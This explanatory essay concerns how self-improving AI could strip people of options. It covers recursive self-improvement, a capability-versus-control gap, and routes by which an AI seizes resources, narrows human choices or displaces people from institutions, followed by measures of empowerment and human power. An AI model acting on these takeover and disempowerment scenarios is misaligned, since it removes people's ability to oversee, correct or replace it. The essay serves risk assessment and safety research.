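# Loss of human options to self-improving AI: how to judge the risk and how to reduce it

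## What options are, and how a self-improving AI could take them away

Loss of human options is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which people stay alive and unhurt but can choose and bring about fewer things, or in the extreme case nothing. Writers on AI safety, philosophy and economics also call it loss of agency, loss of autonomy or human disempowerment. It is a separate danger from the more familiar one that AI might kill everyone.

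Jack Williamson described such a world in "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947). Small black robots called humanoids open a shop under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm" and offer free trials. They tell Underhill, a struggling salesman of older robots, that they have already ended unhappiness on many other planets and that it is time to discuss closing his business. The humanoids take their motto literally and, as Kirkus Reviews puts it in its review of *The Humanoids*, enforce it gently and without exception. They forbid people anything dangerous, exciting or new. Anyone who stays unhappy may be permanently sedated or lobotomized. People in this world are safe and well looked after, but they cannot take risks, start anything of their own or end the arrangement.

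In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) forecasts a similar situation. He compares it to conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot decide in their own interest. An AI far more intelligent than people, and acting in their best interests, would in effect become the guardian of the whole species. People could then either submit or insist on deciding for themselves and do worse. Krook assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. Some readers will reject that moral premise, but the dilemma he describes does not depend on it.

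A catastrophe that kills people is easier to recognise than one that only removes their options, but the number of deaths is a poor measure of how many options remain. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three extreme endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it. They point out that a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, and that the survivors of a disaster with enormous mortality could still have a workable route to recovery. Bostrom (2009) had already defined existential disaster broadly, as any event that would either end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

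### Options and option spaces

An option is a state of affairs that a person could bring about, with a real chance of success, if they chose to. If the humanoids serve Underhill an excellent dinner every night no matter what he wants, the dinner benefits him but is not an option. A legal right to appeal against a decision is not an option either if no appeal has a real chance of succeeding. The definition also covers things that a person could do but never does. Someone who never emigrates still has the option to, as long as the border is open to them and they have enough savings. Lost options are therefore hard to spot, because a person's behaviour can stay the same when an unused option disappears.

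Feeling in control is not reliable evidence of having control, either. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) distinguish the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being in control, from the capacity to cause things to happen. They draw on psychology and neuroscience to argue that a person can have the first without the second, so someone could go on feeling in charge while an AI system increasingly determined what happened.

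Their definition of agency is close to the idea of having options. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, they say that agency requires several valuable goals to choose from, and the means and circumstances to achieve the one chosen. They then write a person's agency at a given time as a sum, F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + …, with one term for each goal g open to that person. The function f scores a goal by its effect on the person's long-term well-being and by the person's capacity to reach it. Only goals that promote well-being enter the sum, whereas options also include foolish and harmful ones. Whether losing such an option matters is a separate question.

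An option space is the set of all options open to a person, a group or humanity at a given time, including options to change course later. A group's option space includes its members' private options and also those they can only use collectively, such as changing a law through an electorate or a parliament. Private and collective options can therefore change in opposite directions. For example, cheap AI tools might let almost anyone make a film or run a small company during the same years in which people collectively lose the ability to decide what AI may be used for.

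Authors differ over which of these they mean. Krook's "autonomy" is mostly about individuals running their own lives. Sienicki and Sienicki's "meaningful human agency" is mostly collective. It is people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component.

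Options to change course deserve separate attention because they protect people's other options. While people can still replace an AI system, switch it off or outvote its owners, they may be able to recover many of the other options they have lost.

### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI might escape correction by improving itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden,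 2023), a history of the field, quotes Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first half of this argument is nearly true by definition, since a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines. For the explosion to follow, each generation must be good enough at design to improve on itself in the next, and the improvements must not dwindle away. There must also be enough hardware and electricity, and the machine must actually do the design work.

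Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes a stronger form of the objection. He argues that the well-known reasons for people to fear an AI more capable than themselves are also reasons for an AI to fear a more capable system, even one that results from its own improvement. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, but he does not rule it out.

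Under Good's condition about docility, people keep control of the machine because it tells them how. This is odd, because their most important option, the one that protects the rest, would then depend on the cooperation of the thing they are trying to control. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that after the explosion people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether utopia or extermination followed would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, which is the aim the humanoids have.

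The process is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses the term this way and reports that specialists still disagree about whether it applies when people carry out some of the steps, supply the hardware or approve each stage. For judging whether people keep their options, a better test is whether they could realistically refuse approval. Conitzer compares a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its even more capable successor.

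By late 2026 AI does much of the work of building AI, but people still direct it. *When AI builds itself*, published in June by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May. Claude-powered agents also designed every experiment in a project on an open problem in AI safety, although people chose the problem and the scoring. The article finds that a large gap remains in AI's judgement about which goals to pursue, and says of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". In November Conitzer described such self-improvement as a real possibility that AI companies, including one named Recursive, are starting to pursue. As an ordinary user, he got an AI to train a language model from scratch with a single general prompt, though the resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it.

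### Why generality and self-improvement matter

A general-purpose AI is a system that can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody specifically built it for. Earlier language systems did the one job their developers had trained them for, such as translation. Burden notes that GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, could add numbers, summarise texts, answer questions and write poems, given only a suitable prompt.

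Options in one part of life usually back up options in another. When power looms took over weaving, a weaver lost his trade, but he could still look for other work, move to another town or join a protest, and some of these options restored part of what he had lost. Unlike the loom, a general-purpose AI system can also compete for the other jobs, advise the magistrate and write the newspaper, so the alternatives people would normally turn to may be changing at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki add that if essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure, their failures can become correlated. As they note, operating across domains does not establish an existential outcome, but it does remove one of the usual reasons to expect a loss to stay within one part of life.

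Self-improvement bears on the options to change course. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a difference between two quantities that vary with time t:

gap(t) = capability(t) − control(t)

Capability means what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. Control means the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap between the two widens when capability grows faster than control. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand that nobody can yet compute. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. A gap may also already be unsafe even if it holds steady.

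Recursive self-improvement could speed up the growth of AI capability and slow the development of human control. Capability could grow faster because software is quick to redesign. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a digital system can modify itself far faster and more fundamentally than a human can. Control could develop more slowly because people would do less of the work and understand less of the result. Anthropic describes one way this could go wrong, in which rare faults in today's models compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control of them. It also describes the reverse, in which well-aligned models find safety solutions that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development. The company says it is least certain about this part of the future.

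If people could not understand the choices an AI faced, its goodwill would not be enough to give them a meaningful say. Conitzer distinguishes three levels that self-improvement might reach: a much stronger form of today's digital AI, an AI that acts directly in the physical world but still reasons in terms people can follow, and an AI that conceives of the world in ways people cannot understand. At the third level, asking people for their views might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful input about going to the park, but it cannot weigh the choice that will decide where it lives. Conitzer does not know how anyone would argue that one level is more likely than another, and suspects that few people have tried.

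### Three routes to the loss

One natural hope is that a well-behaved AI would leave people's options alone. The usual name for good behaviour of this sort is intent alignment, the property of an AI that tries to do what its user or operator wants. The humanoids lack it, at least towards Underhill, who would like to keep his business. An intent-aligned robot would let him. But an AI can faithfully serve a company or a government and take options away from everyone else, and it can give a person what they want today in a way that leaves them with less to choose from tomorrow. So intent alignment blocks some routes to the loss and leaves others open. The main candidates are these:

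- An AI takes control of what people need, such as money, energy or computing power, because these help with almost any goal it might pursue.
- A helpful AI shapes what people choose, so that the alternatives gradually drop out of reach or out of mind.
- Institutions stop needing people, and once machines have displaced human participation, as *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* puts the worry, nothing ties the institutions' growth to human flourishing.

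Only the route through seizing control depends heavily on Good's intelligence explosion. AI could shape people's choices or displace them even if it improved at the ordinary pace of human engineering, although self-improvement would leave less time to notice and respond. If Salib is right that AI systems will be reluctant to build their successors, most of the reasons to worry about these two routes would remain. He concludes that regulators should then give more of their attention to the other risks of AI.

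Discussion of AI reducing humans' "option space" goes back at least to Mitelut and colleagues, who were writing about helpful AI. In their simple simulation, an assistant makes small nudges towards the action that looks best, until a single action crowds out the rest. They describe this as AIs "applying pressure on the option-space of humans to remove lower-value outcomes", and call such a result catastrophic for humanity's future. The assistant in their example is truthful, does not seek power and knows exactly what the person values.

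A drawing in the same paper illustrates the fear. A mouse lives in a small grid, where the other squares hold company, danger, good food, plain food and something unknown. A superhuman AI tries to optimise the mouse's rewards. It removes the danger, then other squares, until the grid contains only what the mouse needs to survive.

The paper's use of "catastrophic" is a judgement that neither the simulation nor the drawing could establish. Both show options disappearing, but not how much those options were worth. An AI that removed only the dangerous square would also shrink the mouse's option space, and few people would object.

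## Deciding which lost options count and when the loss is a catastrophe

If an assessor only counted the squares in the mouse's grid, losing danger and losing company would count as equal losses. The assessor therefore has to decide, before measuring anything, what makes one option space better than another, whether an option counts in full when someone else can withdraw it, and whose options matter. Two people who decide differently can disagree about whether the same society has lost anything.

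### Number or quality

Economists have argued since 1990 over how to rank menus of options by the freedom they offer. The debate began with Pattanaik and Xu (1990), who proposed three axioms. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates them for menus that come from a finite list of possible options:

- Simple anonymity: any two menus with one option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
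- Simple strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Simple independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

Only one consistent ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks menus solely by their number of options, even though each axiom looks harmless. The menus {engineer, teacher} and {miner, porter} show why. Anonymity implies that a person who can only become an engineer is as free as one who can only become a miner. Independence implies that adding "teacher" to both sides keeps them equal, so {engineer, teacher} equals {miner, teacher}. Anonymity also makes "teacher" alone equal to "porter" alone, and adding "miner" to both makes {miner, teacher} equal to {miner, porter}. The two original menus therefore offer the same freedom. Similar steps show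 that any two menus of the same size are equal, and monotonicity ranks a longer menu above a shorter one.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Foster traces the counting result mainly to the anonymity axiom. He weakened the other two axioms, so that a second option need not add freedom and a ranking has to be preserved only when options are added. Anonymity still allowed only counting, and in some versions the count stopped at a ceiling. Foster does offer a limited defence of counting, which is that an assessor who knows only how many options there are has little else to go on. Someone judging the effects of AI usually knows more.

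The economist Amartya Sen objected that the value of the options matters too. Costella (2023) explains in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* that Sen gave a workable form to the intuition that a person's freedom depends on how good the available alternatives are. Someone who can choose only among three ways of going hungry has little freedom, and a fourth way would hardly add to it. On this view, somebody has to judge how good each option is. Sen (1987) accepts this in *Freedom of Choice* and holds that any attempt to add up what people are able to do and be involves value judgements about how much weight to give each item.

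Options that people would not choose can still matter, although standard economics judges a menu only by its best option. By that rule, an AI that gave everyone exactly what they would have chosen and removed everything else would have done no harm. Sen's counterexample is the difference between fasting and starving. Both people go without food, but the one who fasts could have eaten. If somebody locks the larder, the fasting person still eats nothing but has lost a real option and is no longer fasting.

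Foster describes a rule between these extremes that allows for people not knowing what they will want. It suits slow, long-lasting losses better, because nobody knows what people will want in fifty years. In his example, a graduate named Jill may turn out to prefer teaching to civil engineering, or the reverse. Menu A offers her at least as much freedom as menu B if, for every preference she might turn out to have, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. If she could have only one preference, this is the same as the best-option rule. If she could have any preference at all, A ranks above B only when it contains everything in B and more. Between these two cases, more variety tends to raise a menu's ranking, and some pairs of menus can't be ranked.

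It also explains the common intuition that near-duplicates add little. Garnett's example in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* is a fridge with five hundred identical cans of Coke, which offers almost nothing more than a fridge with fifty. Likewise, someone who has a blue car gains more from adding a train than a red car, because the train is better insurance against being wrong about cars. Garnett still thinks the number of options should count for something, and his reasons for caution about judging their quality also apply to AI. Those who rank options can be mistaken, people learn from others who live in ways they disapprove of, and acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life. He is writing about what a state may assume on its citizens' behalf, and an AI that decided for billions of people which of their options were worthless would need at least as much restraint.

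Asking people which options they value can miss losses, because people may adapt their preferences to what they have. In Costella's example, Bob prefers being a doctor to being a farmer, but a new government closes the medical schools and he comes to prefer farming. Judged by his present preferences, he has his favourite option and has lost nothing. Some theorists reply that assessors should use the preferences a person could reasonably hold, but Costella points out that people disagree about what is reasonable and that finding out is hard in practice. She instead considers whether people can express their values by rejecting some of the available alternatives. A simpler precaution is to keep Bob's old preference on the list alongside the new one, so that the closed medical schools still show up as a loss, even though he may really have changed his mind.

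No rule for valuing options will satisfy every plausible condition. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a counterexample to show that five conditions that seem hard to deny cannot all hold. One is that adding an option never reduces the value of a choice. Another is that adding an option that any rational person must like less than the existing ones does not increase that value. An assessor therefore has to give up at least one of the five conditions and should say which.

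### Having options or holding them securely

*Agency-Freedom and Option-Freedom* (Pettit, 2003) distinguishes three views of social freedom. If freedom is non-limitation, anything that restricts a person's choices makes them less free, including poverty or a collapsed bridge. If it is non-interference, only obstruction by other people counts. If it is non-domination, a person is unfree whenever others have unchecked power to interfere with them, even if they never use it. Pettit thinks much of the disagreement arises because people use "freedom" to mean both the options a person has and the person's standing among others.

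The non-interference and non-domination views of freedom differ on whether someone with a benevolent master is free. Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* uses the example of Thorvald and Nora, the couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Thorvald has the power to run his wife's life, but he dotes on her and lets her choose as she wishes. Nobody stops, punishes or tricks her, so she is free by the standard of non-interference, but not by the standard of non-domination, because everything she does depends on his continued goodwill.

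Nora has options, but little protects them. Beaumont's *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* presents Pettit's account as making freedom depend partly on how far laws and other safeguards shield a person's choices from interference that could have happened. An assessor can therefore list the options people have now, and then list those they would keep if the most powerful company, government or AI system turned against them. Someone who runs a thriving business entirely on one firm's AI would have a long first list and a much shorter second one.

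This use of Pettit treats domination as a risk to future options. Pettit makes the stronger claim that Nora would be unfree even if Thorvald were certain never to change, because her choices would still depend on his permission. A reader who finds that claim too strong can still keep the second list, since nobody can be certain about Thorvald, let alone about a system that redesigns itself.

### Whose options

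A group cannot always do everything its members could do individually. If fifty families can each afford the only house for sale in a village, each has the option of buying it, but only one can do so. Averages can also mislead, because large gains for the owners of AI companies could hide losses for nearly everyone else. It is better to look separately at the people with the fewest options, at ordinary individuals, and at what people can decide together.

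Sen's 1987 comparison of India and China shows that a country can be better at preventing famine and still have a lower life expectancy. India had had no famine since independence in 1947. Sen gives part of the credit to newspapers and opposition parties, which could force the government to act when famine threatened. In China, where the press was docile, the famine of 1958 to 1961 killed 16.5 million people by one of the estimates he uses and 29.5 million by the other. But China's public provision of food and health care gave its people a better chance of a long life in ordinary years. In 1984 life expectancy was 69 in China and 56 in India. Sen calculated that India would have had about 3.3 million fewer deaths in 1981 if it had had China's death rates.

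Comparing two countries cannot isolate causes, but Indians had a collective option that helped protect them from one kind of disaster, while many lacked the individual option of living to old age. An assessor who considered only one of these options would have ranked the countries too confidently.

### When a loss is a catastrophe

Most losses of options are not catastrophes. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) grades risks by scope, intensity and probability, and reserves the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. A terminal outcome can leave everyone alive, because the category includes irreversible damage that radically reduces people's potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples include death, severe permanent brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. He classes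 a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade as horrible but endurable for humanity, because humanity could eventually recover.

In three of Nick Bostrom's four kinds of existential disaster, intelligent life goes on. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives, but in a form that covers only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people now value.

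Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* refers to the destruction of the potential for desirable future development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he understands as the set of futures still open to it. This set is close to an option space for the whole species. Ord mentions that one simple way to value this potential is by the best future still within reach. This is the best-option rule again, and it has the same weakness, because a world that kept its best future and closed all the others would count as having lost nothing.

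A test based on potential can also give a different answer from one based on human options. If humanity decided never to enhance itself but could still change its mind, its options would be intact, yet someone who looked only at whether posthumanity ever arrived might call this a crunch. Bostrom's 2002 definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. If AI systems built a magnificent civilisation in which people decided nothing, that life might have fulfilled its potential even though humans had no options left. Someone worried about that outcome needs a test that mentions people.

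Three questions make a workable one. They take their shape from Bostrom's scope and intensity, with permanence pulled out as a question of its own:

- Breadth. Does the loss reach practically everyone, or do some people keep enough options to help the rest?
- Depth. Among the options that remain, could people with quite different aims still live the sort of life they aspire to, without needing anyone's permission?
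- Reversibility. Could people get back what they lost by using options they still have? A rescue that depends on the AI changing its mind does not count.

A loss is a catastrophe for humanity when it is broad, deep and irreversible. Failing on one count, or even two, is not enough, as some simple cases show:

| Case | Breadth | Depth | Reversible? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can ever see a living dodo | Everyone | Slight | No | A regrettable loss |
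| A worldwide tyranny falls after ten years | Everyone | Severe | Yes | Horrible but endurable |
| A conqueror permanently enslaves one people | One people | Severe | No | A catastrophe for them, but not for humanity |
| The humanoids take over every planet | Everyone | Severe | No | A catastrophe, unless a wise guardian is acceptable |

The cut-off for depth is a judgement, and an assessor should fix it before looking at the evidence. Reversibility also needs a time limit, because a recovery that takes three centuries does not help the people who live and die before it is complete. How likely a loss is does not affect whether it would be a catastrophe.

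Handing work to AI does not meet the test by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate a lot may still keep effective decision rights, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They ask for separate evidence that people's influence has eroded and that people have no realistic way to restore it. A society could let AI run its hospitals, ports and tax offices without being in such danger, provided it could take them back in practice.

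### Whether this is distinct from physical harm

In terms of what people lose, death and injury are the same kind of harm as loss of options. Death ends all of a person's options, and illness, injury and hunger end many of them. Extinction is the extreme case, because if an AI killed everyone, human options would fall to zero at once. Bostrom's pairing of death with a life sentence reflects this, and Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise group threats to human existence, autonomy and potential under catastrophic risk.

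Counting lost options separately is useful because people can lose them without dying. The humanoids, for example, would get an excellent score under a safety plan that counted only deaths and injuries. The separate category is most useful when the causes also differ from those of deaths and injuries. An AI that seizes energy and computing power might kill people or merely confine them, and much the same safeguards would help against both. But limits on violence would do nothing about an adviser that gradually narrows what people choose, or about employers and governments that stop needing people.

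A sceptic could reply that options matter only as a means to things like health, income and happiness, so people who have those aren't harmed by losing options they don't use. Sen thinks freedom also matters for its own sake, but he separates three questions that the sceptic runs together: how much freedom people have, how much it contributes to their well-being, and how much weight it deserves in judging a society. The sceptic can consistently say that people have less freedom and that nobody is worse off. But even a sceptic should care about options that work as insurance, such as a free press and elections, which in Sen's account help prevent famine. Both views therefore count the loss of those options as a harm. They disagree about whether people are harmed if their lives are secure and comfortable but they have no way to change them.

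### When fewer options might be better

Having more options is not always better. Foster's claim that a larger menu gives a person a greater opportunity assumes that the person does the choosing, that the extra options have some value, and that the added trouble of deciding does not outweigh that value. If a mortal enemy chose from the menu instead, adding options could only make things worse for the person. Adding a dangerous option can also do harm because it may come about by accident. An AI that removed thousands of pointless insurance tariffs, or disabled a switch that could blow up a laboratory, would benefit people by shrinking their option spaces.

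Laws often remove one option to protect others. A law against murder removes an option from everyone and protects nearly all the other options of the people who would otherwise have been killed. For the same reason, an AI that stopped people from building biological weapons would not be causing the harm at issue here. The assessor should compare all the options of everyone affected before and after the restriction, and check whether people can still repeal it, because a rule that protects today's population could become dangerous if nobody could correct it.

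People also give up options deliberately. Silva-Leander's *Measuring Freedom* quotes Homer's Odysseus telling his crew to lash him to the mast, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He gives up options briefly so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. But he chose this himself, he knew what it was for, and his crew untied him once the danger had passed. A generation that permanently bound itself to an AI would also bind its descendants, who never agreed and for whom the reason might no longer hold.

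AI also creates options, and a fair assessment has to include them. Better medicine would give more people the option of a long life, which Sen calls a momentous capability. A good AI translator lets someone work in a country whose language they cannot speak. But Sen also points out that a bicycle does not help its owner get around if a disability prevents them from riding it. Access to an AI tool is likewise an option only for people who can use it to get something done. If the tool's owner can withdraw it at will, it belongs on the first of the two lists and not on the second. Such gains can easily outweigh small losses elsewhere, but they do not replace the collective ability to change course.

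The hardest case is a wise guardian, an AI that looks after everyone well and permanently, so that people live long, interesting and happy lives but decide nothing important. Many would hesitate to call that a catastrophe. Even Mitelut and colleagues, who want AI developers to make human agency a goal in its own right, concede in a footnote that AIs might be safer and better for human well-being if they chose people's goals for them than if they pursued goals people had chosen.

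Krook answers with the history of American slavery, whose defenders claimed that enslaved people were happy. He cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. This is a good reason to distrust reports of contentment from people who cannot leave. Krook also says that people without freedom cannot be truly happy, but that does not answer the objection, which supposes that they are. The comparison is also weakened because slaveholders exploited the people they claimed to care for, whereas the imagined guardian does not.

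A better reply is that the guardian would be permanent. Parents decide a great deal for young children, but the children grow up, and a court can remove a bad parent in the meantime. A permanent guardian would have to be right about people not yet born, in circumstances nobody has foreseen, and those people would have no way to correct it. Someone who holds that only well-being matters can still insist that a perfect guardian would be no catastrophe. That follows from their premise, and an assessor should record it as a real disagreement about values. But nobody choosing whether to let an AI become irreplaceable will know that it is perfect. If people keep the power to remove a guardian, they might dismiss a good one by mistake, but they could at least reappoint it.

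## Measuring how many options people have

Judging how deep a loss of options is requires comparing what people could do before and after it. Researchers have proposed two ways to measure this, both in bits. One bit is a choice between two alternatives, and each doubling of the number of alternatives adds a bit, so eight alternatives make 3 bits. Empowerment, the older measure, doesn't depend on what people want, whereas human power, the newer one, starts from the goals they might have.

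Suppose Rosa lives in temporary lodging and has to apply to move to one of eight towns. An AI system handles the applications, and at first they all succeed.

### Empowerment: how much a person's actions can change

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a general account of what makes a situation good for an animal or a robot, whatever its task. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person are all useful because they open up more possibilities. Players of the board game Othello already used a similar rule, since a player with more available moves is usually better off. But counting actions can mislead, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions.

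They therefore borrowed the mathematics of communication. A person's actions are treated as a message, and the later state of the world as the signal that arrives. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that the later state S reveals, on average, about the action A. It depends on how often the person takes each action. If Rosa only ever applied to one town, her new address would reveal nothing about her choice, because there was none to reveal. Empowerment avoids this by taking the highest value over all the ways p(a) in which she could spread her choices:

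empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Engineers call this quantity channel capacity. It measures what Rosa could do regardless of her habits, so it suits a definition of options that includes ones people never use.

When every application succeeds, Rosa's new address reveals which of the eight towns she applied for, so her empowerment is 3 bits. Suppose instead that half of all applications fail at random, and that every failure leaves her in the same lodging. A success still reveals 3 bits, but a failure reveals nothing about her choice, so her empowerment is the average, 1.5 bits. If the AI sends her to the same pleasant town whatever she writes on the form, her empowerment is 0.

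The assessor has to choose how far ahead to look. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that the measure detects only what the agent can reach within the chosen number of steps, and that it rises sharply when something the agent can manipulate comes within that range. A short horizon could therefore miss an option that takes years, such as training for a profession.

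The original definition also counts only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. That may be right for a robot learning to use its body, but it fits a voter or a whistleblower poorly, because they may change things without ever finding out. Some later work, including *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), counts effects on the underlying state of the world instead.

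A more serious problem is that empowerment counts every difference a person can make, however pointless. The 2005 paper already accepts this. An animal living in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes gets credit for the flash, whether or not it is any use. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly this can go. In their example a person has four possible goals, and an assistant can offer one of two interfaces:

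- A board of seven switches that affect none of the goals, while the way to every goal is blocked. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- Controls that let the person reach any of the four goals with certainty, while the switches are frozen. The possible histories differ only in which goal the person reaches and when, if at all. There are 13 of them, or about 3.7 bits.

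By this measure the useless switchboard is far better, and adding more switches would widen its lead without limit.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get the outcomes they choose. Suppose the AI starts sending Rosa to town 2 when she applies for town 1, to town 3 when she applies for town 2, and so on, with applications for the last town sending her to town 1. Her address still shows exactly which town she applied for, so she keeps all 3 bits, but she never gets the town she wants until she works out the pattern. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that no statistic that stays the same when outcomes are shuffled among goals can guarantee that people reach any of their goals.

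### Human power: how many goals a person can reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham built their measure around goals. They introduced it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and derived a revised form from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Rosa lives in town 1. The measure covers a list of goals that Rosa might have, so nobody needs to know which one she actually has.

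The first quantity is the goal-attainment probability C. It is the chance that a person in state s would reach goal g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The calculation works backwards from the end:

- If the goal already holds, C = 1.
- If events have ended without the goal, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average of C over the states that could come next.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal that Rosa is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90.

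Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms for C. For example, C must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it must depend only on how likely different courses of events are. These axioms narrow the formula but leave two functions open, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the easiest ones. Reading C as a discounted probability is therefore partly a matter of convenience. If delay is ignored (γ = 1), C is the chance of success. For Rosa, it starts at 1 for every town and drops to 1/2 when half the applications fail.

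Individual power I combines these chances into one number:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

There is one term for each possible goal, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Here the axioms do fix the form, up to the choice of unit:

- The labels of the goals do not matter, and a higher C for any goal means more power. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher, and unreachable goals add nothing. Together these require a sum in which every goal goes through the same function of C.
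- Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes the function curve upwards, so that reliable goals count for more.
- Discounting every C by the same factor never changes a ranking. This makes the function a power of C, with ζ above 1.
- Powers over separate parts of life add up, which requires the logarithm. If Rosa could also choose freely among four jobs, she would have 8 × 4 = 32 combinations, and her 3 bits and 2 bits would add up to 5.

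When every application succeeds, the sum is 8 × 1 = 8 and Rosa has 3 bits, the same as her empowerment. When half of them fail, the result depends on ζ. With ζ = 2, each town contributes (1/2)² = 1/4, so the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit. With ζ = 1 she would have 2 bits, and with ζ = 3 she would have 0 bits.

The exponent ζ therefore sets how much less an unreliable option counts than a reliable one. The 2025 paper compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that have four different possible results in total. Both choices are worth 1 bit when ζ = 1, but the choice between coin tosses is worth 0 bits when ζ = 2.

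Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly because of a symmetry. If a lottery assigned Rosa to one of the eight towns whatever she did, each C would be 1/8 and the sum would be 8 × 1/64 = 1/8. Her power would be −3 bits, the negative of the 3 bits she has when she decides everything herself. The symmetry is convenient, but it isn't evidence about how people value reliability. An assessor should try several values of ζ and distrust any conclusion that depends on a particular one.

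The table gives both measures for Rosa's various situations, with ζ = 2:

| Rosa's situation | Empowerment (bits) | Human power (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every application succeeds | 3 | 3 |
| Half of all applications fail at random | 1.5 | 1 |
| The AI swaps the towns around and she does not know | 3 | Minus infinity |
| One town is open, and applying elsewhere leaves her in the lodging | 1 | 0 |
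| The AI sends her to the same town whatever she does | 0 | 0 |
| A lottery assigns her to a town | 0 | −3 |

When only one town is left, the sum is 1 and Rosa's power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Her options have shrunk to zero in the precise sense that here she can surely get one of her goals but has no other goal to choose instead. She still has 1 bit of empowerment, because she could deliberately end up in the lodging by applying to a closed town. Human power doesn't count that choice, since the lodging is not on her list of goals.

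Power can also be negative. If Rosa can try for only one town and has a 50% chance of reaching it, her power is −2 bits. A person who cannot reach any goal has a power of minus infinity. Someone with 0 bits can still have a choice to make. If Rosa can try for any one of four towns, each with a 50% chance of success, her power is 0 bits, but she can choose which town to try for.

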